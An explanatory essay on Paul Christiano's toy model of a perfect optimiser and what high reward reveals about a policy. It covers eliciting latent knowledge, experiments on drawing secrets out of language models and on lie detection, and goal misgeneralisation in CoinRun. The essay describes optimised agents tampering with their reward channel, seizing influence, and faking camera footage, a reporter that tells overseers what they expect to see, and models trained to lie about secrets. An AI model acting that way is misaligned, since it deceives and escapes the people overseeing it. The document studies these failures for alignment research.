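# Inferring the behaviour of optimised agents from their reward, and searching for inputs that make them misbehave

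## What are the three claims, and where do they come from?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Most modern systems are produced by a kind of search. A training process starts with a program that does nothing useful, then scores its behaviour and adjusts it many times. At the end, the developers know the score precisely but know very little about how the system works inside. Alignment researchers therefore want to know how much they can infer from the score about what the system will do, especially in situations where nobody has observed it yet.

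In *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (June 2019), Paul Christiano proposed thinking about this problem by imagining a box that always finds the best-scoring program, with little computation. Christiano worked on the safety team at OpenAI around that time, according to *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019). He listed three ways in which his imaginary case looked easier than real machine learning. First, high reward is clearer evidence about a policy that really was optimised. Second, there is no need to worry about whether the optimisation worked. Third, one can search directly for an input on which the policy behaves in a given way.

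### Policies, rewards and training

A policy, written π, is a rule or program that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next. For example, a controller for a room heater might read the temperature as cold, mild or warm, and switch the heater on or off. If we write 1 for on and 0 for off, in the order cold, mild, warm, the sensible policy "on when cold, otherwise off" is the string 100. There are eight such policies, from 000 to 111.

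The reward is the number by which training scores a policy's behaviour. The heater might earn one point for every hour in which a thermometer on the wall reads between 19 and 21 degrees. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the usual definitions. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards,

V(π) = E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜ is the action the policy takes there, and R is the reward. The optimal policy is π* = argmax V(π), and "argmax" here means the policy that reaches the highest value, as distinct from the value itself.

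Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that use rewards to find a good policy. When the controller tries heating a room that is already warm, the reward drops, and the training algorithm makes that action less likely next time. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls a method "model-based" if it uses a model that mimics the environment, as Christiano's construction does. "Model-free" methods learn by trial and error alone.

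Gradient descent is the main method for training neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. For each number, it computes whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. For example, with a single number w and an error of (w − 3)², the slope at w = 0 is −6. A step of one tenth of the slope moves w to 0.6, the next moves it to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3, where the error is zero. Gradient descent is a local search because each step depends only on the slope at the current point. It can therefore stop where the error is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest possible.

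Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. The odds after seeing the evidence (the posterior odds) equal the odds before (the prior odds) multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a shop stocks 100 heater controllers. Ten are well designed and pass a trial 90% of the time, and ninety are carelessly designed and pass 20% of the time. A customer picks one at random and it passes. The prior odds that it was well designed were 1 to 9. A pass is 4.5 times as probable for a well-designed controller as for a carelessly designed one, so the posterior odds are 1 to 2. The probability that the controller is well designed has risen from a tenth to a third.

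### A box that always finds the best string

Let U be a program that takes a string of n bits and returns a number. Christiano's box, which he named Opt, takes U and returns the string with the highest score:

Opt(U) = argmax U(x), over all x in {0,1}ⁿ.

Opt takes only n times as much work as running U once. For the heater, U could take a three-bit policy, try it for a week and return the points it earned. Opt would find 100 in three trials, while checking every policy would take eight.

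The box saves little time at three bits, but its advantage grows quickly with the length of the string. At n = 40, the box takes as long as 40 runs of U, while brute force has to score every string in turn, which takes 2⁴⁰ runs, or about 1.1 trillion. If one run takes a millisecond, the box needs 0.04 seconds and brute force needs almost 35 years. Each extra bit adds a millisecond to the box's time and doubles the time for brute force. Forty bits is only five characters of ordinary text, whereas a small neural network with a million 16-bit parameters is a string of 16 million bits.

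Since a string of bits can encode a program, Opt can also search over programs. Christiano thought this use was the most like modern machine learning, though he called the resemblance vague. Unlike Opt, which finds the best program by definition, real training has no guarantee of finding it.

Nobody knows how to build Opt. In an early reply to the post, Wei Dai remarked that the promised amount of computation surely couldn't be enough for every U, because in the worst case the search does take 2ⁿ evaluations. Christiano agreed. A design that uses Opt must therefore treat it as a black box, calling it without relying on how it works inside. When U involves chance, as a week's trial in changeable weather does, the natural definition of "best" gets complicated. Christiano left this matter open, but suggested picturing a box that returns a random string within one standard deviation of the optimal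 expected score.

### Two calls make an unaligned AI

With such a box, building a capable and unsafe AI takes very little work. Christiano called his version an unaligned benchmark, meaning a system whose competence an aligned AI should match. It has three steps.

1. Collect data from many sensors. One of the inputs is a "reward channel", the line over which the reward number arrives.
2. Call Opt to find a program M that predicts this data well. Here U takes a candidate program and scores its predictions against the recordings.
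3. Call Opt again to find a policy π that earns high reward when it interacts with M. Here U takes a candidate policy, runs it inside M, and adds up the reward that M predicts.

For the heater, the data would be a log of temperatures, switch positions and points. M would be a program that predicts the next temperature and the next point after any action, and π would be the controller that collects the most points in the simulation M provides. At the scale Christiano had in mind, the sensors cover much of the world and the actions include anything a computer can do.

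The second call causes a problem because U ranks policies by the number that M predicts will arrive over the reward channel, and an accurate M also predicts what will arrive after someone has tampered with the channel. Suppose the heater controller has a robot arm. It can now earn points either by keeping the room at 20 degrees or by keeping the wall thermometer at 20 degrees, regardless of the room's temperature. If the second plan has the higher predicted total, Opt returns it, and no malice is needed for this to happen.

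Whether tampering earns more than honest heating depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose honest heating earns 22 points a day, because the room is too cold for two hours each morning, while the tampering policy earns nothing for the ten days it takes to reach the thermometer and 24 points a day after that. Over 100 days honest heating earns more, with 2,200 points to 2,160. The two are level at 120 days, and over a year tampering earns more, with 8,520 points to 8,030. Christiano also includes a long time horizon as a condition. He says that if the horizon is long and the reward channel is hard to influence, the system may competently acquire influence in order to achieve a high reward. If the channel takes real effort to reach, access, money and helpers are worth acquiring first. Rohin Shah, who drafted a summary of the post in the comments, thought seizing the reward channel was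 the most obvious of the usual failures.

Christiano later gave a fuller version of this story in *My research methodology* (2021), for a related design in which people rate predicted videos of possible futures. The predictive model captures more about the world than the raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model represents but the raters can't see, such as changing a configuration file to open a security hole, or sending an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The plan then uses that influence to control what the cameras show. A convincing fake can look better than any future that is really available, so the search picks a plan that produces the fake. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain, and that it might take a long time.

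### A second policy that answers questions

The challenge is to use Opt to build an AI that is as competent as the benchmark and stays on its users' side. Christiano wanted a system that acquires influence just as effectively as π, uses it to give people the security and resources "to reflect and grow wiser", and remains responsive to their instructions.

His proposed method uses a second policy, π⁺, which answers questions. Its answers should reflect "everything π knows", a phrase he admitted is slippery but explained as what an idealised Bayesian would believe after learning that π achieves a high reward. He had already tried to define a similar relation in *Towards formalizing universality*, where a question-answering system has to be better informed than any particular simpler computation.

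Users could ask π⁺ for the best thing to do in a given situation and act on the answer. If π embodies some clever fact about gaining influence, π⁺ can draw on the same fact, so people who rely on π⁺ lose nothing by not running π. Christiano also hoped that π⁺ would know enough about human preferences to be corrigible, meaning roughly that it would let people correct it. The heater's owner might ask whether the controller has a plan under which the thermometer reads 20 while the room freezes.

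Christiano named the scheme's two gaps. It still needs a written objective, U, that rewards π⁺ for good answers, and an argument that a suitable π⁺ exists and is only slightly more complicated than π.

The demand for "only slightly" comes from competitiveness, a recurring requirement in Christiano's work of this period. He wrote in *Desiderata for AI alignment* (2017) that avoiding unsafe AI is easy, since one can build a spreadsheet instead, and that the difficulty is in doing so without giving up too much. A developer that adopts an inefficient safety method alone will fall behind, so such methods need coordination between firms and between countries. Without it, the most efficient systems will come from whoever is willing to accept the largest risk of catastrophe. His second reason was to limit wishful thinking in research, because it is fairly easy to tell whether a method is plausibly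 competitive but very hard to tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive one will turn out to be.

For Opt, he wanted the proportional overhead to shrink towards zero as the models grow, but would accept a constant factor at worst. If π⁺ needs 10,000 bits more than π, the overhead in length is 10% when π has 100,000 bits and 0.01% when π has 100 million. A π⁺ that always needed twice as many bits as π would meet only the weaker standard.

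The number of calls to Opt matters for the same reason. A safe design has to use Opt, since nothing else makes an exponential search fast, but the benchmark calls it only twice. A design that called it a thousand times on policies of the same size would need about 500 times as much computation. This counts against iterated amplification, Christiano's main proposal for real machine learning, because it trains a sequence of systems, each helping to oversee the next. He saw that the extra computation could be limited if each new policy were overseen by copies of a policy half as long. Counting back from the last policy, the lengths would then be 1,000,000, 500,000, 250,000 and so on, and all the calls together would take at most twice as much computation as the last one. He thought it more likely, though, that a solution would avoid amplification.

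Wei Dai suggested dropping the requirement at first and aiming for any aligned design, however slow. Christiano was willing to relax it, for example to allow a polynomial slowdown, but not to remove it. He wasn't sure what would count as a solution without it. Imitating a human and running the imitation fast might qualify, but he doubted that the difficulties of doing so would be much like the ones he cared about.

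### The three claims

The claims come near the end of the post, under the heading "Thoughts on feasibility". Christiano has just conceded that real machine learning may be easier to align than Opt, because local search offers something that Opt lacks: at every step there is a current policy, which can help to score the next one. He then lists "some ways in which the optimizer case seems easier":

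1. The optimiser is a simpler model and so more amenable to analysis. The Bayesian update from the fact that π gets a high reward is "more straightforward when π is actually optimized".
2. "We don't have to worry about optimization difficulty."
3. Once a policy π is in hand, one can "directly search for an input" that makes it behave in a certain way.

That is nearly the whole text. Each claim is stated in a sentence or two, with no derivation, and all three are comparisons with ordinary machine learning.

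In the first claim, "actually optimized" means that π is the output of Opt. Someone who knows U and knows that Opt returned policy 100 also knows that none of the other seven heater policies scored higher, whereas someone who gets 100 from a real training run knows only its score and that training stopped there. The claim concerns the update that defines "everything π knows", so it bears directly on whether anyone can write the objective for π⁺.

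In the second claim, optimisation difficulty covers everything that keeps a real search from finding the best-scoring policy: local minima that trap gradient descent, actions the policy never tried during training, and too little computation. If a designer with Opt writes an objective and shows that a good π⁺ would score highest on it, they can assume the box will return a policy with that score.

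The third claim is that Opt can search for inputs that make its own output misbehave. For example, a larger heater controller might act on its last twenty readings, each in one of four temperature bands. Each reading takes two bits to encode, so a history of twenty takes forty. Let U(x) be 1 if the controller switches the heater on after history x although the room is already hot, and 0 otherwise. One call to Opt, which counts as 40 runs of U, returns a history that triggers the fault if any of the 1.1 trillion possible histories does. Christiano wrote in the comments that if a program can test whether a model behaves badly on a given input, Opt can search for any input where it does. He wrote that the result could be a system that works well on the inputs it was trained for and doesn't fail badly on others.

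### Why a proof of impossibility would also help

Christiano didn't assume that anyone could align Opt. He wanted to find either an alignment strategy that keeps working as systems grow more powerful or a clear argument that none exists, and a simple model is useful for both. Working on one gives practice in making impossibility arguments. If no design can align even Opt, understanding why would help show what a solution must look like in harder cases. It would also give a sense of what an impossibility result for realistic systems might look like, and whether it would be strong enough to guide action or convince a sceptic. In *My research methodology*, he counted such a result as a second "victory condition" and put the chance of finding a strategy that at least looks as if it works at 25–50%.

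Christiano called a proof about Opt "slightly bad news" for real training. A single step of local search seemed to him very similar to generating a bunch of options and picking the best, so he would be surprised if people could align one and not the other, though he allowed that a long sequence of steps might help. He also considered a version of the benchmark without magic, where Opt is a brute-force search that takes all 2ⁿ runs. Such an AI would be terrible, but people could run it, and a safe rival would have far more time to work with. If even that benchmark proved too hard to match, he would feel relatively pessimistic about aligning machine learning.

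Dai objected that aligned AI could easily be impossible without any clear argument to show it. Christiano replied that when a design problem is impossible, there is often an argument for why, but granted that this was not obvious and that "you might just be out of luck". Dai pointed to cryptography, where researchers generally can't show that a cipher is unbreakable and rely instead on many clever people having tried and failed to break it.

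## What does a policy's high reward tell us about the world?

Christiano defined "everything π knows" as what an idealised Bayesian would conclude from π's high reward, without looking inside π. The Bayesian assigns a probability to every hypothesis about the world, can work out how well any policy would do under each one, and updates by Bayes' rule. Hypotheses under which π's choices would be good become more probable. If π drills for water at one spot in a desert and earns a high reward, the Bayesian concludes that there is probably water there, even if no part of π's code represents water.

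### What a choice of door reveals

Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel and only has time to open one of two doors. Let F be the fact that the parcel is behind the left door, which has a prior probability of 0.5. An observer learns which door the policy opens but doesn't see its score. If Opt chose the policy and the policy opens the left door, the observer can be certain of F, because Opt would have returned the policy that opens the right door if the parcel had been there.

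Now suppose the policy came from a trial-and-error learner that finds the better door 80% of the time. The learner ends up at the left door with probability 0.8 if F is true and 0.2 if F is false. Seeing it end up there raises the odds on F from 1:1 to 4:1, so F now has a probability of 0.8.

In general, for a hypothesis h about the world,

P(h | π) ∝ P(h) × P(the process returns π | h),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With Opt, the last factor is 1 if π is the best policy under h and 0 otherwise (leaving ties aside), so the Bayesian only has to know how the reward works. With a real learner, the factor depends on how training goes wrong, and an average success rate doesn't settle it. Another learner might always find the parcel when it is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. It also succeeds 80% of the time overall. Yet if it picks left, the probability of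 F is only 0.71, and if it picks right, F is certainly false. An observer who wants the correct update needs to know the pattern of the learner's mistakes, and for a large neural network that would be very hard to write down. Real optimisation makes the update cleaner because there are no mistakes to model.

Seeing the score helps too, but 60 points for the left door might be excellent or poor, depending on what the right door would have earned. Since Opt chose the left door, we know the right door would not have earned more.

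Christiano's construction requires another step of inference, because Opt scores π inside M, the program that predicts the sensor data. A high reward is therefore evidence about M first, and it is evidence about the real building only if M models the doors correctly.

### Other reasons why a choice might pay

Suppose the computer that records the score is behind the left door. With probability 0.1 it is unlocked, and the robot can then type in a higher score than any delivery would earn, so left is the best door wherever the parcel is. Opt therefore picks left whenever F is true, and one time in ten when F is false. If Opt picks left, the odds on F are 1 to 0.1, which gives a probability of 0.91 instead of 1. The probability that the computer is unlocked rises from 0.1 to 0.18. Either an unlocked computer or a parcel on the left would make left the best door, so the Bayesian becomes more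 confident of both.

More data can remove the doubt caused by a learner's mistakes without removing the doubt caused by tampering. Suppose ten buildings have the same layout. F is true in all of them or none, and the computers are unlocked in all of them or none. A learner with an 80% success rate, whose mistakes are independent, picks the left door in all ten. If tampering were impossible, the odds on F would be 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. With the 10% chance of tampering, they are only about 10 to 1, the same as for Opt's single choice, because unlocked computers would explain all ten choices at once.

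So high reward is evidence about what gets rewarded. To conclude anything about the parcel, the observer needs separate grounds for thinking that the score depended on it. The observer also learns only about the world from this evidence, and needs a further argument to predict what π will do later.

### Ascribing beliefs to a program

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* starts from a program's beliefs instead of its reward. He calls a question-answering system, A, "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any sufficiently simple computation C. For example, if C produces a computer design with a working back door, A should know about the back door.

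To find out what A believes, people ask it and take its answers at face value. C is harder because it could be any program at all, including one that never answers a question. Christiano listed several ways to ascribe beliefs to it:

- Put questions to C in some encoding. Either take the answers as its beliefs, or ask what beliefs would explain them.
- Treat C as trying to achieve something. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves may make sense only if it believes that Black wins a certain line of play.
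- Ask what C's output depends on. If a program prints 1 for some number and would have printed 0 had the number been composite, one can say it knows the number is prime.
- Look at one part of C, or at C under one condition. A bilingual program that answers differently in English and Spanish can have two sets of beliefs.

Christiano required A to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method yields, rather than choosing one of these methods. He never defined "reasonable", but the main idea was that the method of ascribing beliefs shouldn't do the difficult computation itself. For example, a program that prints "yes" to every question doesn't know that 97 is prime, although a generous interpreter could read its output that way.

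One commenter objected that there is no general way to deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs, even with a preference for simple explanations, so an interpreter who attributes beliefs to C is choosing them. I think this would be a serious problem for a theory that needed each program to have one true set of beliefs.

Christiano's theory considers every reasonable way to read C's beliefs, including silly ones, so it doesn't need to pick out the correct one. Silly beliefs are easy to improve on, so the only beliefs that are hard to match are those that took C substantial computation to get right.

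### When one set of beliefs dominates another

"Better informed" can't mean more accurate about everything, because learning a true fact also moves some beliefs away from the truth. Someone who sees clouds is right to raise their estimate of the chance of rain, but if the day stays dry, their new estimate is less accurate than the old one.

Christiano therefore defined the comparison from an observer's point of view. Let E be the observer's expectations, and let E₁ and E₂ be the two sets of beliefs to compare. Each assigns an expected value to every quantity. E₁ dominates E₂, in the observer's eyes, if

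E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ of the two sets of beliefs. "Nice" means roughly that Φ is simple to define and that one could confirm it from finitely many estimates. The left side is what the observer expects X to be after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer expects E₁'s estimate of X to be, given the same information. If the two are always equal, the observer trusts E₁ completely, whatever they hear about E₂.

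For example, let X be 1 if a bridge collapses this year and 0 if it doesn't. E₁ gives a collapse a probability of 0.3 and E₂ gives it 0.05. If E₁ dominates, an observer who knows both numbers will also assign 0.3. An observer who settles on 0.2 must think E₂ reflects something E₁ doesn't, so for that observer E₁ doesn't dominate.

This makes dominance subjective. A could satisfy the definition and still be wrong, if the observer is wrong to trust it. Christiano thought this was good enough for his purpose of removing a reason to expect disaster. If C forms a plan to trick A, an observer for whom A dominates C doesn't expect the plan to work. He added that someone who picks C from very many programs may find one that does trick A, so the definition should then cover the whole process, including the selection.

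More awkwardly, E₁ has to know every fact the observer knows, even a number the observer has just thought of. A commenter suggested the weaker condition that once the observer has heard E₁'s estimate of X, learning anything else about E₁ or E₂ should not change the observer's estimate. A reply gave a counterexample in which E₁ knows that one envelope holds $10 and another holds $30, but only the observer knows which envelope they will get. E₁'s estimate of the prize is $20. If the observer then hears what E₁ believes about each envelope, their estimate changes to $10 or $30. The weaker condition therefore fails even though E₁ lacks only a private fact about the observer.

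Some programs have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs, so no fixed A can dominate all of them. Christiano therefore let A's resources grow with the complexity of C, ideally making A only slightly more powerful than C. He treated idealised versions with perfect optimisation separately from practical ones.

### Recovering a program's premises from its success

Many programs work for reasons nobody has explained. For example, C might search through programs until it finds one, f, that correctly answers a set of old questions, and then use f to answer new ones. That record is a good reason to trust f, so A can't simply ignore methods it doesn't understand. Christiano asked whether a careful Bayesian could use the fact that f works to infer what f implies. The Bayesian he had in mind was HCH, an imaginary hierarchy in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can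 consult further copies.

In the easiest case, f makes short deductions from a few axioms. For example, it might predict poker games from the rules of poker and the axiom that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. HCH can follow the deductions and compute how probable the old answers are if the axioms are true. If that probability is high, HCH can use Bayes' rule to increase its confidence in the axioms, then reason from them to the same conclusions as f.

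Suppose f uses the twitch to call Bob's bluffs, and would be right 70% of the time if the axiom is true and 50% if it is false. If it is right in 28 of 40 calls, that record is about 27 times as probable if the axiom is true as if it is false (1.4²⁸ × 0.6¹²). A prior of 0.1 for the axiom would then rise to about 0.75. But if C found the axiom by trying a thousand equally implausible ones, a prior of 0.001 would be fairer, and the posterior would be less than 3%. With 200 calls and the same success rate, the record would be about 14 million times as probable if the axiom is true, which would settle the matter under either prior.

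In the second case, f predicts events by simulating physics. HCH can run the same simulation, see that it fits the old answers, and conclude that the physics is accurate. The new difficulty is that the simulation may contain facts that aren't expressed in human terms. If f simulates a room atom by atom, and Alice and Bob are in the room, then f arguably has many beliefs about Alice and Bob. To extract them, HCH has to find a bridging hypothesis, a rule that connects positions of atoms with facts like "Alice is standing by the window". A bridging hypothesis becomes more credible when it explains other facts that HCH already knows. Christiano hoped that finding one wouldn't be much harder than finding the physics, since physics that explains high-level facts must already encode part of the connection.

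### Where the recovery gets hard

Christiano then made up a stranger method, in which a program predicts whether the stock market will go up today. The program fills in a square table of numbers, where each row and each column stands for some uncertain property of the world, and row 0 stands for "the market goes up". One can read the entry in row i and column j as the probability that properties i and j are both true. The program imposes constraints that any such probabilities must satisfy. For example, if properties i and j together imply k, the entry for i and j can't be larger than the entry for i and k. Among all the tables that satisfy the constraints, the program picks the one with the largest determinant and reads off the top-left entry as its prediction.

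Suppose the table covers two properties. The first is certainly true, and the second, that the market goes up, has unknown probability p. The four entries are 1, p, p and p, so the determinant is p − p², which is largest at p = 0.5. With no other information, the program therefore forecasts even odds that the market goes up.

If a large version of this program predicts the market well, a Bayesian easily learns that its predictions are good. The rest of the table may contain accurate beliefs about thousands of other properties, but it is harder to use because we don't know which row stands for which property or whether to trust the entries. One could look for an argument that the method ought to work, but Christiano thought that the argument might be much harder to find than the program, and that a version people can follow might be much longer than the program. He also doubted that every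 good method has a clean argument behind it.

Christiano hoped to rely on simplicity instead. One explanation for the program's success is that maximising the determinant under these constraints happens to give good predictions. Another is that the real world tends to match tables with large determinants, once each row is given its proper meaning. The second explains both why the constraints fit what we know and why the predictions are good, so a Bayesian who prefers simple explanations might come to believe it, and with it the rest of the table. Christiano called this discussion pretty speculative, partly because he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applied to the case. The recovery is therefore secure only when f's reasoning consists of steps that HCH can follow and interpret.

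He was more optimistic about programs that design other programs. If f designs a new method g, people can trust g because they trust f and f has reasons to trust g. A system that knows what f knows also knows those reasons. He worried much more about opaque computation that "just works".

### Honest answers and believable answers

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) returned to the problem at the Alignment Research Center, asking in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train a model to report what it knows. Their example applies the design from *My research methodology*, in which people rate predicted videos, to an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Some of the more complicated action sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor forecasts the misleading video correctly, so something in its computation must reflect the tampering. They again infer the model's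 knowledge from its success, and the hard part is getting the model to report that knowledge.

The obvious approach is to attach a second component, a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates the predictor's internal representation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, for example, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. The two reporters agree when the situation is simple and the camera is working, but if the diamond is gone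 and a clever plan has made the camera show it in place, the translator answers that it is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

If people never make mistakes in the training set, the two reporters earn exactly the same score, so the score doesn't change the prior odds on which one training has produced. But if people get five of 1,000 training questions wrong, the translator disagrees with five labels and the simulator with none. A real training process might still end up with the translator, but Opt would always select the simulator, because it scores higher. As with the unlocked computer, the behaviour that earns the most reward differs from the one the designers wanted, and perfect optimisation makes the unwanted behaviour more certain. The objective missing from Christiano's 2019 scheme for π⁺ would have to avoid this problem.

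Some proposals try to give a higher score to a reporter that says what happened than to a human simulator, which says what a person watching the camera would believe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a pair of worlds in which the camera shows the same thing, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, so a designer could reward reporters whose answers vary with what happened.

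### Experiments on drawing out hidden knowledge

Researchers have since studied a more modest version of the problem in language models. They test whether a method can make a model state facts that it has learned and the experimenters also know. Accuracy tests don't measure this. According to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), most leading models at the time scored well on truthfulness tests but showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure.

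Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they had one. One model knew the user's gender, one followed an instruction written in a code, and one gave hints about a secret word. To check that each model had learned its secret, they gave it a task it could do well only by using the secret. The gender model, for example, answered questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The original models performed at or near chance, while the trained ones did about as well as a model that had the secret in its prompt. This is the door example in reverse, since the experimenters knew F and used the high score to find out whether the model knew it.

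A smaller model then had to guess the secrets. The best method was to write the beginning of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model with the secret continue it. The smaller model then guessed correctly more than 90% of the time for gender and for the coded instruction, but the method worked much less well for the secret word. Methods that read the model's internal state also helped, though less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its internal state may contain no trace of it. In an earlier draft, these internal methods looked unrealistically good on the secret-word model because that model's narrow training data biased its internal activity towards the secret.

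Models censored for commercial or political reasons are a more natural test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly. The researchers wrote 90 questions and listed over 1,500 facts that good answers could mention. Across ten answers per question, a small Qwen3 model's answers included 26% of the facts. After the model was trained on general examples of honesty, they included 73%. None of the examples concerned the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model. Showing a model 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers also worked well, including on much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1.

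No method removed all the false answers, and some of the methods that reduced them may not have made the model more honest. Filling the prompt with ordinary conversation also helped, as did training on ordinary chat data, which suggests that the methods work partly by disrupting the censorship. This might work less well on an AI that hides things more robustly. The ground truth also came from another language model that answers these questions freely, whereas the diamond problem is about facts that no human or other source can supply.

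Catching a false answer may be easier than getting a true one. When Casademunt and colleagues showed censored models their own answers as if another model had written them, the models judged those answers almost as well as an uncensored model did. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) got their best results from training on general examples that discourage deception and from prompts that encourage honesty. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies by open models. But on unfamiliar kinds of lie, the detectors barely beat simple prompting, and larger models with only a prompt often did better.

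Some of these results are hard to interpret because of an old problem: it is hard to tell what a model believes. A model trained to claim the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe the new claim, or may produce it as a reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving argued in *Did you lie?* that many test models don't meet this condition, so neither catching nor missing their "lies" means much. They surveyed seven families of such models and, for most, found limited evidence that the model held the belief it was supposedly hiding. They then built 13 new test models and used the models' written reasoning to check for the hidden beliefs.

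*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to the diamond problem. They tested methods meant for questions that people can't answer reliably. Some use no labels and look for a pattern in the model that behaves as truth should, for example by giving opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. Others train the model on easy labelled questions, as with the reporter in the vault, in the hope that it will also answer hard ones correctly.

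However, other patterns can behave like truth. The researchers took pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. A method that tracks what somebody in the prompt believes makes a simple version of the human simulator's mistake.

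The methods also had trouble when malicious examples were rare. Canavan and colleagues tested how well the methods ranked malicious computer commands below safe ones, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only a method trained on separate easy questions scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters and 0.67 with one of 8 billion. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but not reliably. The researchers could measure all this because they had the correct answers. The methods are meant for situations where nobody has those answers, so a method could keep failing unnoticed until it fails catastrophically.

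## What does high reward tell us about behaviour in untested situations?

A policy's high reward can tell an observer a good deal about the world and still leave open what the policy will do next. The developers have its code, but if the policy is a large neural network, they can't work out from the code how it will behave in an unscored situation, meaning one in which training never measured its reward. As far as they can tell, they could be holding any of a large number of policies. The posterior over policies gives each candidate a probability in the light of the reward:

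P(π | reward) ∝ P(π) × P(reward | π).

The prior, P(π), covers everything apart from reward that makes training more likely to arrive at one policy than another, such as the structure of the network. The formula treats training as if it picked policies in these proportions, which is itself open to dispute. To compare two candidates, divide one posterior by the other:

P(π₁ | reward) / P(π₂ | reward) = [P(π₁) / P(π₂)] × [P(reward | π₁) / P(reward | π₂)].

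If both policies earn the same reward in every scored situation, the last factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. Further reward of the same kind can make both more probable than some worse policy, but it never changes this ratio.

### Two ways to win a video game

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Suppose the coin sits at the far right of every training level. A policy that always goes right will collect every coin, and so will a policy that heads for the coin wherever it is.

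Suppose "go right" has a prior of 0.02, "get the coin" has a prior of 0.005, and all other policies share the remaining 0.975. The trained policy collects every coin in 100,000 levels, which rules out all policies except the first two. Their priors sum to 0.025, so their posteriors are 0.02/0.025 = 0.8 and 0.005/0.025 = 0.2. Each is now 40 times as probable as before, but "go right" is still four times as probable as "get the coin". A developer should therefore still assign probability 0.8 to the policy running past a coin in the middle of a level.

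Suppose we add one training level where the coin is somewhere else and "go right" misses it. Real training might not reject a policy for a single miss, so we assume the result is only e³ (about 20) times as probable under "get the coin" as under "go right". The odds on "get the coin" then rise from 1:4 to about 5:1, a probability of 0.83. A second such level would raise the probability to 0.99.

If U includes even one such level, "go right" scores below the maximum and Opt can't return it. Christiano's first claim therefore applies to predictions of behaviour as well as to facts about the world, as long as U scores the situation in question. But if every scored level has its coin at the right, the two policies tie for the highest score, and knowing that Opt produced the policy gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

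### What happened when researchers moved the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels of a game, always with a coin at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call it "goal misgeneralisation" when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one rewarded in training. The reward function was not at fault, since it gave reward only for reaching the coin.

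An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so a success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a later repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, rather than from having partly learned to seek coins.

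Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels with randomly placed coins. When just 2% of levels had them (about 2,000 in 100,000), the agents were much more likely to pursue the coin at test time, and higher shares made this more likely still. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues got a similar result with less varied coin positions. When they spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

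This is encouraging, but by the toy calculation a handful of levels should have been enough. Each level seems to have less effect in real training than in the calculation, or else the network never contained purely one policy or the other. A maze game in the same study gave a similar result. During training, a piece of cheese always lay in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. The researchers then retrained agents with the cheese anywhere inside a small region around the corner. Heading for the corner was no longer a perfect strategy, yet the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Opt would have dropped the corner policy as soon as another policy scored higher.

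"Go right" was only one guess about what the CoinRun agent had learned, since it might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. The researchers made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right. The training method also uses a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. It took a specially designed level to show that the two components had learned different substitutes for the coin.

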